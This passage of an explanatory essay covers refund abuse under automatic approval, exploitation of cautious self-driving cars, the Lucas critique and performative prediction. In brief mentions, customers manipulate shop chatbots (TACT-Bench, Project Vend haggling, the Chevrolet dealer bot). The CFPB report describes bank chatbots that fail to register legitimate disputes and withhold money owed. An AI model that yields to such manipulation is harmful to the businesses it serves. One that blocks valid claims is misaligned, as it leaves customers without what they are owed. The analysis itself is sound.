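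*Memory across conversations* makes it harder to try again. If each attempt has a one-in-20 chance of success, a customer who tries up to 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding. If the shop recognises the customer and stops considering the same request after three attempts, the chance falls to about 14%. This only works if the shop knows who is asking. It can require customers to log in, but that is a nuisance for someone with a quick question, and a determined person can open another account.

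A record of past requests can also count against someone who did nothing wrong. A customer may ask twice because the first chat disconnected or because she has found her receipt. Banning people is riskier still. When a Gizmodo reporter tested another Chevrolet dealer's chatbot with odd questions, the site suspended his chat access. A customer with an unusual problem could be suspended in the same way and lose her only way of reaching the shop at night.

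Letting a chatbot remember past conversations might help a manipulative customer. In *TACT-Bench*, assistants failed more often after a legitimate request earlier in the same conversation. If the same thing happens across conversations, a customer could make several honest purchases before asking for something improper. A shop could guard against this by using separate software to count past requests and concessions, without showing the model the earlier conversations.

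## Refund abuse when approval is automatic

Software automatically approves many small refunds on the basis of a short form and perhaps a photo. *Refund abuse* means claiming money back on false or exaggerated grounds because the claim is likely to succeed. In *Refund abuse*, the payments company Stripe distinguishes this from chargeback fraud, in which a customer asks the bank to reverse a payment through a formal dispute. A false refund claim goes through the shop's ordinary process and often leaves no sign that anything was wrong, so refund abuse is hard to count.

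### From the complaint to the money

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed 29 people who handle refunds for merchants or for platforms such as Taobao and Pinduoduo. In the process the paper describes, a buyer reports that some fruit arrived rotten and usually attaches a photo. Software checks the price, the wording of the complaint and the account's history. One platform worker said that claims of up to 20 yuan, about $3, are mostly approved automatically, without the buyer returning anything. A merchant said the same of an ordinary account's first few requests.

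If the goods are expensive or the account has claimed refunds unusually often, a person checks whether the buyer's story fits the evidence. A person also takes over when the buyer rejects the software's offer. Practice varies between platforms, and one worker thought software should not normally handle any claim for a refund without a return.

Shops waive the return when shipping, handling and inspecting the goods would cost more than they are worth, according to the trade site Practical Ecommerce. The shop then has only the customer's word and photo as evidence.

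### Why leniency pays at first

Suppose a refund costs a shop $15, and a review costs $5 and is always accurate. Reviewing an honest claim wastes $5 because the shop still owes the refund, while reviewing a false claim saves the $15 refund. Reviewing every claim therefore saves money only if more than a third are false. If 2% are false, approving everything loses an average of 30 cents a claim, far less than the cost of a review.

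The same arithmetic explains why shops review larger claims. If 2% of claims are false, a $5 review pays for itself on refunds above $250. If 10% are false, the threshold drops to $50.

The share of false claims will probably rise above 2% once people learn that small claims always pass. Suppose the shop receives 980 honest claims and 20 false ones a month, and loses $300 by approving them all. If the false claims rise to 100, it loses $1,500, but reviewing all 1,080 claims would cost $5,400, so it keeps approving them. Reviewing becomes cheaper only after false claims pass 490 a month, when the shop is losing $7,350. A manager who chose the cheaper option every month would therefore let losses grow almost 25-fold before reviewing any claims.

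This calculation leaves out deterrence. If reviewing every claim stopped people from filing false ones, the shop would have only the 980 honest claims to check, at a cost of $4,900. Reviewing would then pay for itself if at least a quarter of claims would otherwise be false. But staff would find no false claims, which would tempt the manager to stop reviewing. Checking a random share of claims might deter some people for less money.

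It also assumes that whoever approves the refund pays for it. Many merchants told Zhang and colleagues that the platform makes the decision but merchants bear the loss. Such a platform saves nothing directly by reviewing claims, so approving them is cheaper for it however many are false, at least until merchants leave. One fruit seller made about one yuan of profit per order, so one false 20-yuan refund would cancel the profit on about 20 orders. However, the worker who mentioned the 20-yuan limit said that the platform pays for those refunds itself.

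### What the fraud figures count

A shop needs to know what share of its small, automatically approved claims are false, but the figures that trade bodies and fraud-prevention companies publish don't measure that.

The National Retail Federation, a US trade body, and Happy Returns, a company that handles returns for retailers, estimate that about 14% of retail returns are fraudulent, at a cost of more than $100 billion a year. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg*, which gives this estimate, also reports a forecast that online returns will cost brands $379 billion in 2026. If the 14% is a share of value, returns total more than $700 billion, well above the online forecast, so much of the fraud probably involves goods returned in stores. If 14% of the $15 claims in the example were false, approving them all would lose an average of $2.10 per claim, which is still less than the cost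 of a review.

*What is Refund Fraud-as-a-Service and How Does it Work?*, by Netacea, a company that sells protection against automated attacks, cites a survey that put fraudulent returns at $25.3 billion in 2020. Fraud may have grown a great deal since then, but the two estimates may also be based on different definitions, so we can't infer the effect of automation from the gap between them.

In Britain, the fraud-prevention body Cifas and the University of Portsmouth found that one in 40 consumers admitted making a false refund claim, according to Media Drum World's *Shops face AI-faked photos of ‘broken’ goods in refund claims* (2026). That is a share of consumers, and the share of claims that are false can be much higher. If 25 of a shop's 1,000 customers each make one false claim in a year, and one in ten of the others makes an honest one, about 20% of the claims are false.

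Most figures on AI-made evidence come from companies that sell fraud prevention. One of them, Forter, reported that refund claims with doctored images rose by more than 15% during 2025, a figure published by WIRED and repeated in DCOD's *E-commerce : l'IA industrialise les arnaques au remboursement* (2026). Without a starting number, a 15% rise could mean 23 cases instead of 20 or 23,000 instead of 20,000. Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026) reports Forter's finding that such claims are the fastest-growing form of return abuse, but a new form of abuse can grow fastest while still being rare. In TechRadar's *AI image tools*, Forter's marketing chief cites an industry survey in which 57% of merchants reported rising refund and policy abuse, but that figure doesn't show how much abuse rose for any of them.

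### Who makes false claims

Wirtz and Kum (2004), in *Consumer cheating on service guarantees*, tested whether people cheat more when they have more to gain, as the game of chicken would predict. They studied guarantees under which a business compensates customers when its service falls short. In all three studies, the size of the possible gain had no effect on cheating. People who intended to buy from the business again cheated less.

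If this also holds for automatic refunds, lowering the limit from $15 to $10 would reduce the loss on each false claim but wouldn't make many more people honest. Trusting regular customers more would also make sense, since they have a relationship to lose.

Only people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, responded to opportunity. They took advantage of particular combinations of gain and ease of claiming, or of gain and whether they planned to come back. A lenient policy may therefore leave most customers' behaviour unchanged but still attract a minority who look for such openings. The studies are more than twenty years old, so they can't show whether people feel freer to cheat software than staff, as the experiments on the machine penalty suggest.

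Some customers may also misunderstand the law. Media Drum World reports that 17% of British adults didn't think a dishonest refund claim was illegal. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can commit fraud by making a false statement for gain, even if they make it only to a system or device.

### Fraud that worked on human staff

Organised refund fraud was well established before shoppers could make fake photos with AI. *Having Your Cake and Eating It* (Sun, Oest and colleagues, 2021) studied posts up to early 2019 on four online forums and identified 2,251 people who offered to obtain refunds for others, and 264 merchants they advertised as targets. These people deceived human customer-service staff, often on the phone. They most commonly pretended that a parcel had never arrived, which doesn't require a photo.

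One well-known seller obtained refunds worth at least $81,159 in about three months. Sun and colleagues calculated this total from 85 customers' screenshots, and two large US merchants confirmed several of the refunds. Sun and colleagues also cite reports of two schemes that cost Amazon €300,000 and $1.2 million. Netacea mentions a man who defrauded one business of $300,000 over three years. A determined person can therefore take large sums, but these cases don't show how many people try.

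The sellers typically charged 15% to 30% of the order's value, with a minimum of $30 to $50. Paying $30 for a $15 refund loses money, so small automatic refunds mainly suit people who act alone or groups that file many claims for themselves. The sellers also limited what they would claim, because expensive goods were more likely to trigger an investigation.

Many of them advised against defrauding small businesses. One wrote, "just refund big companies, not small shops that can't afford the loss". Automatic approval can lead buyers to break this rule without realizing it, because they may think a huge platform is paying for the refund when a fruit seller is.

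Much of the weakness comes from the rule that allows refunds without a return. An employee who had to approve every claim under 20 yuan would approve the same false claims as the software. Software applies the rule faster and more consistently, and it may never flag a suspicious claim. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues that the platform sometimes refunds a buyer after a single exchange, before the merchant knows about it.

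A shop could measure how much people respond to the automatic refund limit by raising it from $15 to $20 in some regions and not in others. Goods worth $18 would break as often as before, so if claims on them rose over the following months only where the limit had changed, people would be reacting to the limit. Some of the extra claims could come from honest customers who previously hadn't bothered to ask for a refund.

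### Photographs of damage that never happened

Generative AI has made it much cheaper to fake a photo. People on the forums paid forgers to edit photos. A merchant told Zhang and colleagues that anyone can now do this by giving an AI an instruction. Paying a forger makes little sense for a $15 refund, but free AI images make this kind of fraud worthwhile even for the small claims that software approves.

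Several businesses have caught fakes because they got an object wrong:

- Naetive Studio, a small British firm that makes customised mugs, received a photo of a smashed one whose pieces "didn't even add up to make a mug", its founder told the BBC.
- Boll & Branch, an American company that sells bed linen, received photos of torn sheets in which the cotton didn't fray properly. One picture carried an AI watermark.
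- A seafood seller received videos of supposedly dead crabs, as DCOD recounts. One crab had nine legs, and the number of males changed from one video to the next.

The mug case is still only a suspicion. The firm asked for more pictures and got no reply, but nobody has shown that the customer broke the law. Boll & Branch has stronger evidence because of the watermark, and its customer didn't respond when staff asked to see the damage on a video call.

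Cases like these are weak evidence of how good most fakes are, because nobody reports the ones that succeed. They also don't show how common fakes have become. Jordan Shamir, whose company Yofi sells fraud prevention to thousands of brands, told Modern Retail that Yofi had gone from seeing occasional cases to seeing them daily. If that meant one case a day among 2,000 brands, each brand would see one about every five and a half years on average.

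Patterns across many claims can reveal fraud that a single photo doesn't. *When customers are deceivers*, an article in Financial Express, reports that the Indian food-delivery company Zomato investigated a sudden rise in complaints about smashed cakes and found that customers had edited many of the photos. It also describes a customer of another Indian service who received one cracked egg and used AI to make the whole tray look broken. He had a valid complaint about one egg, which makes the exaggeration harder to detect than an invented complaint.

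Some customers still damage the goods themselves. They put hair in food, and merchants in China have described buyers ripping clothes or breaking mirrors. Software that detects edited images can't catch them because their photos are real.

### When software refuses money it owes

Many customers have the opposite problem. *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes bank customers who couldn't get a chatbot to recognise a dispute or put them through to a person. One was told twice that a dispute was open and that credit would arrive within 48 hours, but neither the dispute nor the credit ever appeared. Another tried to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, got stuck in a loop with a virtual assistant and expected a late fee.

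The report is based largely on complaints, so it can't show how often this happens, and it covers banks and older chatbots. Still, it gives reason to doubt that automated service is always generous. The bureau also suggests that some companies may choose automation because it is less likely than staff to waive a fee.

The same system can be too generous to some people and too strict with others. According to the bureau, some chatbots recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. On the Chinese platforms, certain words in a buyer's messages can prompt software to intervene, and it often approves the refund. In both cases, the outcome depends partly on how the customer words the complaint. People who make many claims can learn which phrasing works, while someone who complains once a year, or isn't fluent in the language, has no chance to learn it.

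### What stricter rules cost honest customers

No review is fully reliable. Suppose that a $5 review catches 80% of false claims but wrongly refuses 5% of honest ones, and that each wrongful refusal costs the shop $40 in lost business, net of the $15 refund it kept. Reviewing every claim then saves the shop money only if more than half are false. This calculation doesn't include the losses of honest customers who were refused money they were owed.

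*Image checks* can reduce the number of reviews by flagging suspicious claims. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people distinguished AI-made images from real ones about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table applies that rate to the earlier 20 false and 980 honest claims, assuming that every claim includes a photo, every false claim uses an AI-made image, and the checker is equally accurate on real and fake images. It also shows a hypothetical checker that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real photos. With either checker, each flagged claim then gets a $5 review, which is assumed to be always correct.

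| | Right 61% of the time | Invented better checker |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 12 | 19 |
| Honest claims flagged | 382 | 10 |
| Cost of reviewing flagged claims | $1,970 | $145 |
| False refunds prevented | $180 | $285 |

Only 2% of claims are false, but review with the better checker still pays for itself, though ten honest customers have to wait. With the weaker checker, the shop spends almost $2,000 to save $180, and 97% of the people it questions are honest.

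*Zomato CEO Deepinder Goyal exposes rising refund fraud* reports that platforms increasingly reject altered photos or send them to staff for review. But signs of editing don't prove that a claim is false, since an honest customer may have brightened a dark picture to make a crack visible. Companies that sell detection tools also rarely publish the tools' error rates on real claims.

Asking for a video is more reliable for now because video is harder to fake convincingly, but one merchant said that most buyers decline to film themselves unpacking an order. Many probably weren't filming when they opened the box, and others may have already thrown the broken item away. In a survey that Sun and colleagues ran before AI images became a concern, 25% of people minded having to provide extra proof. Only 69% were willing to keep shopping with a merchant that asked for it, compared with 90% for one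 that investigated claims on expensive goods.

*Claim histories* inconvenience honest customers only when the shop misreads them. Suppose that 2% of a grocer's deliveries contain a damaged item, and the grocer stops automatic refunds after three claims a year. A customer who orders 100 times a year and reports all damage honestly has about a one-in-seven chance of exceeding that limit. Someone who orders ten times a year could file three false claims without exceeding it. Counting claims per order would be fairer to the frequent customer.

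Scores that combine such signals are also sometimes wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite results in which only 60% to 80% of flagged accounts were fraudulent. Some criminals use accounts stolen from loyal customers, because a long and clean history attracts less attention. The thief then benefits from the owner's good score, and the owner may inherit a record of suspicious claims. *Account limits* have a similar weakness, since people can open new accounts to get around them, and honest new customers have no record to support their claims.

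*Requiring the goods back* is the most dependable remedy if someone inspects them before issuing the refund. In the €300,000 case, Amazon waited for returns, but the person sent back dirt several times, and Sun and colleagues think nobody inspected the parcels properly. The requirement is useless for a spoiled meal and expensive for a cheap mug. If it led one in five of the 980 honest claimants to give up, those customers would lose $2,940 in total, while the shop would save $300.

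The harm can go beyond money when the product is dangerous. Fraudsters use fake receipts and photos to claim refunds for recalled products, and one recall administrator described 20,000 suspected false claims. In April 2026, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission asked for advice on how to prevent this without making remedies harder to get. *When Recalls Go Rogue*, a summary of the 20 replies by the law firm Foley, reports that several recommended physical returns as the surest protection. It warns that the extra effort would probably mean fewer people take part, so some would keep using the unsafe product.

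Human reviewers can help an honest customer get past the software if they have time to look at the claim. Workers told Zhang and colleagues that they handled too many cases to investigate properly and could lose a bonus for responding slowly. Their platforms didn't reward them for catching fraud, and they approved claims by default if they found nothing wrong. A shop that sets the same targets could pay people to review every claim and still approve almost as many false ones as the software did.

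Refusing refunds on suspicion is also risky for the shop. According to guidance that Media Drum World cites, sellers in Britain must repair or replace goods found to be faulty within six months unless they can prove the goods were sound when the customer bought them. Photos taken during packing can provide some of that proof without requiring anything more from the customer, but they can't show what happened to the parcel in transit.

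## Why designers did not plan for people's reactions

A shop that automatically approves small refunds may know that some claims are false and still save money by paying them. It is harder to tell whether the makers of self-driving cars made a similar calculation or just didn't expect people to take advantage of the cars. They could have read about the possibility, because several people had predicted it in print by early 2017, years before robotaxis became common in San Francisco.

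### What was in print by early 2017

Millard-Ball summarised his crosswalk model for city planners on 27 October 2016 and noted that most analyses assumed self-driving cars would cooperate with each other. He later told UC Santa Cruz that people usually assumed everyone would be "nice and cooperative". David Fields, a transport planner in San Francisco, found the forecast believable. He said a car in lower Manhattan or the French Quarter of New Orleans could stop completely once people realised that it wouldn't move while they were in the way.

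Four days after Millard-Ball's summary, Marketplace's *Volvo is leaving its driverless cars unmarked to avoid bullying* (2016) reported that Volvo would make its first self-driving cars look like its ordinary ones. The company planned to lease 100 of them to London motorists from 2018, according to Car Keys' *Britain's self-driving Volvos will be unmarked to avoid being bullied*. Discover's *Volvo Fears Human Drivers Will Bully Driverless Cars* quotes Erik Coelingh, a senior technical leader at Volvo, who was "pretty sure" that people would challenge marked cars by braking hard in front of them or getting in their way. All three articles rely on one interview in the Observer, so they count as a single source, but that source is a named executive describing his own company's plan.

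Marketplace also mentions a London School of Economics survey of nearly 12,000 European drivers, which suggested that aggressive drivers would try to take advantage of self-driving cars. Few of the respondents had probably encountered one by then.

In January 2017, the robotics researcher and entrepreneur Rodney Brooks described the problem in *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, using examples from the streets around his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He asked whether people would tease the cars by pretending to step off the kerb. He thought a driverless car might be stuck for hours at a busy crosswalk nearby. Human drivers get through because pedestrians eventually take pity and wave them on, but he expected pedestrians to stop doing this if the car couldn't signal back. He also mentioned a manufacturer that was disguising its trial cars, but this was probably Volvo, so it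 doesn't independently confirm the interview.

The warnings may not have reached many engineers. Three months after Millard-Ball's paper came out, Brooks wrote that he hadn't seen the problem discussed. He suggested that technologists had not addressed it because it was more social than technical. In 2021 Paul Hansen, a trade editor, wrote that the public and city planners had lately noticed the paper, though the car industry had not. But *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*, a reply to Brooks, says that many car companies were already experimenting with how their cars interact with people. Hansen also mentions a developer who wanted to scare off pedestrians by making the car lurch towards them, though Hansen thought people would soon learn that the threat was empty.

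### Three possible explanations

Companies launched cars that were so easy to exploit, even though the idea was in circulation, possibly because the models and simulations that engineers used left out people's reactions. Companies may also have foreseen these reactions and accepted them, because a crash is far worse than a delay. Or they may have been unable to observe the reactions until large numbers of cars ran without staff.

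A company's records could help distinguish these explanations. If engineers left the reaction out, their simulated pedestrians would never change their habits, and the delays after launch would have surprised the engineers. If managers accepted it, the records should include estimates of the delay from before launch and a decision that it was acceptable. If nobody could observe it, the early trials would show no change, and people would start to change their behaviour only after the staff left the cars. Outsiders don't have these records, but they can assess how well each explanation fits the technology and the public evidence.

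### How replayed traffic hides the reaction

In an invented example, a car on a busy route passes 200 pedestrians waiting to cross. In the company's recordings, which come from cars with a person behind the wheel, 1% of pedestrians step out. A prediction model trained on these recordings learns how people behave when they think the driver might not stop.

Engineers then test new driving software in *non-reactive simulation*, which replays other people's recorded behaviour regardless of what the simulated car does. Two of the 200 recorded pedestrians step out, and the car stops for 6 seconds each time, so the test predicts 12 seconds of delay per trip.

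After launch, people learn that the car always stops, and the share who step out rises to 10%. The car now stops for 20 people and loses 120 seconds. The simulation was right that the car would stop for everyone who stepped out and lose 6 seconds each time, so its entire error comes from underestimating how many people would step out.

Some flaws in this kind of test are easy to notice. If the new software brakes where the recorded car drove on, the replayed car behind may run into it, because it can't respond. Engineers can fix this with simulated drivers who react within seconds. But if the simulation leaves out what people would have learned over three months, the engineers get a number that is too low but plausible, and nothing on the screen looks wrong.

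Non-reactive simulation can also lead engineers to choose the wrong policy. Suppose they compare this polite car with a firmer one that is equally safe but creeps forward before giving way. Each of the firmer car's stops takes 9 seconds because both sides hesitate, but stepping out is less attractive, so the share of people who do it rises only to 3%. The table shows the seconds lost per trip.

| Share of pedestrians who step out | Polite car | Firm car |
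|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in the recordings | 12 | 18 |
| 3%, once people know the firm car | 36 | 54 |
| 10%, once people know the polite car | 120 | 180 |

The polite car loses less time in every row, so it does better in replay whichever recordings the engineers use. But on the street, each car changes how people behave, and the polite car loses 120 seconds while the firm one loses 54.

The company can retrain its prediction model on recordings made after launch. The model then correctly predicts that 10% of people will step out, but the delay remains and may grow. If the retrained car slows slightly for everyone at the kerb and loses half a second each time, slowing for the 180 people who don't step out adds another 90 seconds. People who see the car slowing also have one more reason to step out.

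Some developers seem to have hoped that people would adapt in a more helpful way. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, Brooks quotes a 2018 interview in which Andrew Ng, founder of the self-driving company Drive.ai, proposed working with the government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate". Brooks found this so odd that he hoped Ng hadn't said it. The interviewer had asked about a pedestrian on a pogo stick, so the answer is weak evidence of what Ng thought about exploitation.

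### The Lucas critique

Economists had met the same problem decades earlier. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised how they used statistical models to compare government policies. The models described how people had spent, invested and set prices in the past, and economists assumed that this behaviour would stay the same when they simulated a different policy. Lucas objected that people base their behaviour on the policy they expect, so changing the policy changes the behaviour too.

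His best-known example is the link between inflation and output. A seller who sees the price of her own goods rise can't tell at once whether demand for them has grown or all prices are going up, so she responds partly as if demand had grown and produces more. Inflation therefore raises output only when it is unexpected.

Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a per cent, and people expect 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. An economist with many such years of data sees a dependable link between inflation and output, and may advise the government to keep inflation at 4%. Once people expect 4%, the extra output disappears.

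Lucas accepted that these models were good at short-term forecasting, but argued that this was no evidence that they could compare policies. Forecasters kept their models accurate by adjusting them for recent errors, much as a company retrains a prediction model on last month's recordings. A self-driving car can predict pedestrians' current behavior very well even if its designers don't know how a different driving policy would change that behavior over the next year.

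As a remedy, Lucas suggested estimating how people's behaviour varies with the policy. For a self-driving car, this would mean measuring how the share of pedestrians who step out in front of it depends on how reliably it yields. Lucas thought such estimates had some hope of working when a policy changed openly and people understood the new rule. If the policy changes without notice, people find out gradually and their response is hard to predict. A software update that makes a whole fleet more assertive overnight is likely to cause this problem.

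*Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* tried another remedy on two existing models of the American economy. It simulated different rates of money growth, assuming that people form their expectations rationally. Car designers could similarly simulate pedestrians who already know the car's policy and step out whenever they benefit from doing so. Such a simulation would probably overstate the problem, since many real pedestrians act from habit or courtesy.

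The Lucas critique doesn't show how large the error is. If people treated self-driving cars exactly as they treat human drivers, replay would give the right answer. Participants in the Dutch overtaking simulator did roughly that.

### A stable policy may not be the best one

Computer scientists have since put the problem into mathematical form. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it concerns. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, for example, which makes a default more likely. They measure how well a model does by its performative risk:

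PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* ~ *D*(*θ*)

For the car, *θ* is the policy that the company deploys, and *Z* is one encounter with a pedestrian. The loss ℓ is the number of seconds the car loses in the encounter. *D*(*θ*) is the mix of encounters that deploying *θ* produces, and E is the average over that mix. The policy therefore affects both how the car handles each encounter and which encounters it has. Replay leaves out the second effect because it keeps *D* as it was in the recordings. For the polite car, this gives an average loss of 0.06 seconds per pedestrian when the true figure is 0.6.

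A policy is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces leads back to the same policy. The polite car is stable. On its own recordings, in which 10% of people step out, it loses 120 seconds and the firm car would lose 180, so retraining gives the engineers no reason to switch. The firm car isn't stable, because it loses 54 seconds on its own recordings and the polite car appears to lose only 36. Engineers who relied on those recordings would switch to the polite car, and the delay would then rise to 120 seconds.

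A policy is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss once people's reactions count. Of these two cars, that is the firm one.

Perdomo and colleagues show the same gap using a coin whose bias depends on a model's prediction. For some parameter values, the coin lands heads 75% of the time when the model predicts 75%. The prediction is exactly right, so retraining doesn't change it. But predicting 83% would give a lower average squared error, because the coin would then land heads about 77% of the time and be easier to guess. A model can therefore forecast people accurately without being the best model to deploy.

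The gap can be small. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable policy close to the best one when three conditions hold. The loss must change smoothly with the policy, it must curve upwards around a single lowest point, and a small change in the policy must have only a small effect on behaviour. Pedestrians' behaviour may not meet the third condition. A car that fails to stop once in a million encounters differs little from one that fails once in 10,000, but pedestrians may be willing to step out in front of only the first.

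*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also counts adversarial attacks as a form of performative prediction. In these attacks, someone changes an input as little as possible to get a different result. A cone on the hood or a made-up story in a refund form works much the same way.

### Reactions that take weeks

In the original framework, the same policy always produces the same behaviour, however long ago the company launched it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the response depend on the current state of the population as well as the policy, and allows some groups to learn faster than others. People who walk the same street every day would probably work out a robotaxi's policy long before tourists did.

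Suppose the share of people who step out starts at 1% and each week closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 10%. It would reach 2.8% after one week, 6.3% after four and 9.4% after twelve. The corresponding delays on the invented route would be 34, 76 and 113 seconds. A company that ran a one-week trial would miss most of the eventual delay.

The company could still estimate the final share without waiting for it. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) proposes a method that uses recent changes to estimate where a population will settle. In the example, the share rises by 1.8 percentage points in the first week and 1.44 in the second. If each week's rise is 80% of the last, the rises add up to 1.8/(1 − 0.8), or 9 points, which brings the share to its final 10%.

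Real learning is unlikely to be so regular, since one popular video could teach people across a city in a day what would otherwise take months. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend in any way on every model deployed so far. This is more realistic, but a designer who wants to predict next year's delay still has to assume something about how people learn.

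A simulation can include people's reactions but not their learning. In the crowd simulator that Trautman and Patel used, pedestrians responded to the robot but gave way more easily than real ones. The T-junction simulation by Reddy and colleagues (2025) assumes that drivers adapt to automated cars, so it can't show how long they take to adapt.

The simulated customers in *TACT-Bench* (2026) react from one message to the next, but their tactics are planned in advance, whereas real customers find out over several weeks what works and tell each other. Nakash and colleagues (2025) came closer to the result of such learning by letting their simulated customer study the airline's policy first. This kind of test can estimate how exploitable a chatbot will be once people know it well, but not how long that will take.

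### A robot that ran from children

Designers have sometimes modeled people's reactions. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes one example, *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015). Researchers remotely operated a robot in an Osaka shopping complex. When someone blocked the robot's path, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it went the other way. Unsupervised children, especially in groups, blocked it on purpose, and some went on to hit and kick it.

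The team built a statistical model and a simulation of this behaviour, which happened mostly when children were in groups with no adults nearby, and used them to design an escape rule. The robot estimates the risk of abuse from how long a person has been interacting with it, how crowded the area is, and whether the people around it are taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. If the risk is high, it heads for a taller person or a busier area, where an adult may step in. This makes the children more likely to get into trouble without making the robot dangerous.

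In a companion study, 74% of the children interviewed described the robot as human-like, and half thought their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. Only 23 children gave usable interviews, but their answers suggest that making a machine seem more alive won't reliably protect it, at least from children.

The researchers could build their model because they had watched the children first. Their data came from children facing a robot that asked politely and turned back. Children who learned the escape rule might block the robot's way to the nearest adult instead, so the Lucas critique applies to that rule as well.

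### Whether the delay was worth accepting

A company that had correctly predicted people's reactions might still have launched the polite car. On the hypothetical route, the firm car saves 66 seconds per trip, which is worth 55 cents if an hour of a car's time is worth $30. If the firm car were slightly less safe and a serious crash cost the company $1 million, one extra serious crash in every 1.8 million trips would cancel the saving.

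In San Francisco in 2023, Cruise lost the use of half its fleet after one collision with a fire engine, while the cone protests took up only a tiny share of the two companies' driving time. A manager who compared these risks would have had good reason to tolerate the cones.

This shows that accepting the delay was reasonable, but not that anyone made the comparison. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people, such as passengers who miss a train, drivers stuck behind the car and riders trapped by someone who won't get out of the way. Waymo eventually made its cars more assertive, which suggests that too much caution had become a problem for the company as well, but this isn't evidence of whether managers had expected people to take advantage.

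### What companies could have measured before launch

It is partly true that nobody could have observed the reaction earlier. KQED reports that San Francisco's self-driving cars started out with safety drivers, and many later ran empty. A pedestrian who sees someone behind the wheel can't be sure whether the software or the employee will decide, and so has less reason to treat the car differently from an ordinary one. When there are only a few self-driving cars, most people also meet them too rarely to learn much. Brooks predicted in IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People* that the trouble would appear months or perhaps years after the cars reached the market.

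But companies could have measured some of these reactions sooner. In the minibus trial in La Rochelle and Trikala, people needed only weeks and a single vehicle to learn how it behaved, because it kept to one commuter route. Soni and colleagues needed only a disguised Prius and 18 volunteers to measure how drivers respond to the look of a self-driving car.

Coelingh had thought of such an experiment in 2016. In IBTimes UK's *Autonomous Volvos will look like normal cars to prevent bullying*, he says it would be scientifically interesting to mark some of the cars and see whether other road users reacted differently. He wasn't sure how they would react, and Volvo planned to leave all of the cars unmarked "just to be on the safe side". This would have protected the motorists in the trial, but it also meant that Volvo couldn't compare reactions to marked and unmarked cars.

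Volvo's case makes it unlikely that ignorance explains the lack of planning across the whole industry. It seems more likely that some engineers expected people to take advantage of the systems' caution but had no good estimate of how many would, and worked for companies with strong reasons to put safety first. Simulations that left out learning would have underestimated the resulting delay, so managers may have accepted it without knowing how large it would be.

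The makers of customer-service chatbots have weaker excuses than the makers of self-driving cars. Refusing an undeserved discount injures nobody, so they had no crashes to avoid, and they didn't need a fleet on the streets to see how people would behave. A few employees could have found out in an afternoon by haggling with the chatbot, much as Anthropic's staff did with the shopkeeper in Project Vend. The supplier of the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot said that pranks were not normal shopper behaviour, which was probably true of the shoppers it had seen until then.

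## When being easy to read makes a system easy to exploit

Designers who expect people to take advantage of a system still have to decide how much to reveal about it. *Legibility* is how easily an observer can tell what a system is doing or about to do. *Exploitability* is how much a person who knows the system's policy can gain at its expense. A system can become more exploitable as it becomes more legible. For example, a pedestrian who can see that a car is stopping for her is safer, but she also learns how to make the next car stop.

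### Legible motion and predictable motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gives legibility an exact definition and distinguishes it from predictability, which people often treat as the same thing. Legible motion lets an observer work out the robot's goal quickly and confidently, while predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

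Moving predictably can conflict with making a goal clear. If a robot's hand moves straight towards a green object, the movement is predictable, but for a while the hand could just as well be heading for the red object next to it. Swinging wide of the red object makes the path odd but the goal clear sooner. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with handwriting, which people make neater for a reader than for their own diary.

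Their model assumes that observers expect a robot to be efficient. Each path has a cost *C*, such as its length, and the most predictable path to a goal is the cheapest one. An observer who has seen only the start of a path, *ξ*, judges each possible goal *G* by Bayes' rule:

P(*G* | *ξ*) ∝ P(*ξ* | *G*) P(*G*)

P(*G*) is how likely the goal *G* seemed beforehand. P(*ξ* | *G*) is how likely the robot would be to start this way if *G* were its goal. It shrinks exponentially with the effort this start would waste, so each wasted unit makes the start about 2.7 times less likely.

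The same reasoning applies to a car that will either stop for a pedestrian or drive past her. Suppose she initially thinks both are equally likely, and that each way of driving wastes some invented number of units of efficiency. A car that brakes late has barely slowed when she first judges it. That wastes nothing if the car is going to stop and half a unit if it is going to drive past, so she puts the chance of a stop at 62%. Braking early wastes half a unit if the car is going to stop, because it could have kept its speed for longer, but three units if it is going to drive past, so she puts the chance of a stop at 92%. For a car that is going to stop, braking early is a little less efficient but much more legible. Tran and colleagues report that early braking conveyed a car's intention in virtual-reality experiments.

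Exaggeration helps only up to a point. In Dragan and Srinivasa's user studies, people became confused and less confident about the robot's goal when its motion strayed too far from what they expected. A car that stopped 40 metres short of a crossing would probably have the same effect.

### Why safety favours a car that people can read

A pedestrian who can tell which cars will stop won't step in front of one that will keep going. Unlike the family in the University of Copenhagen's example, she also won't stand at the kerb while a car waits for her.

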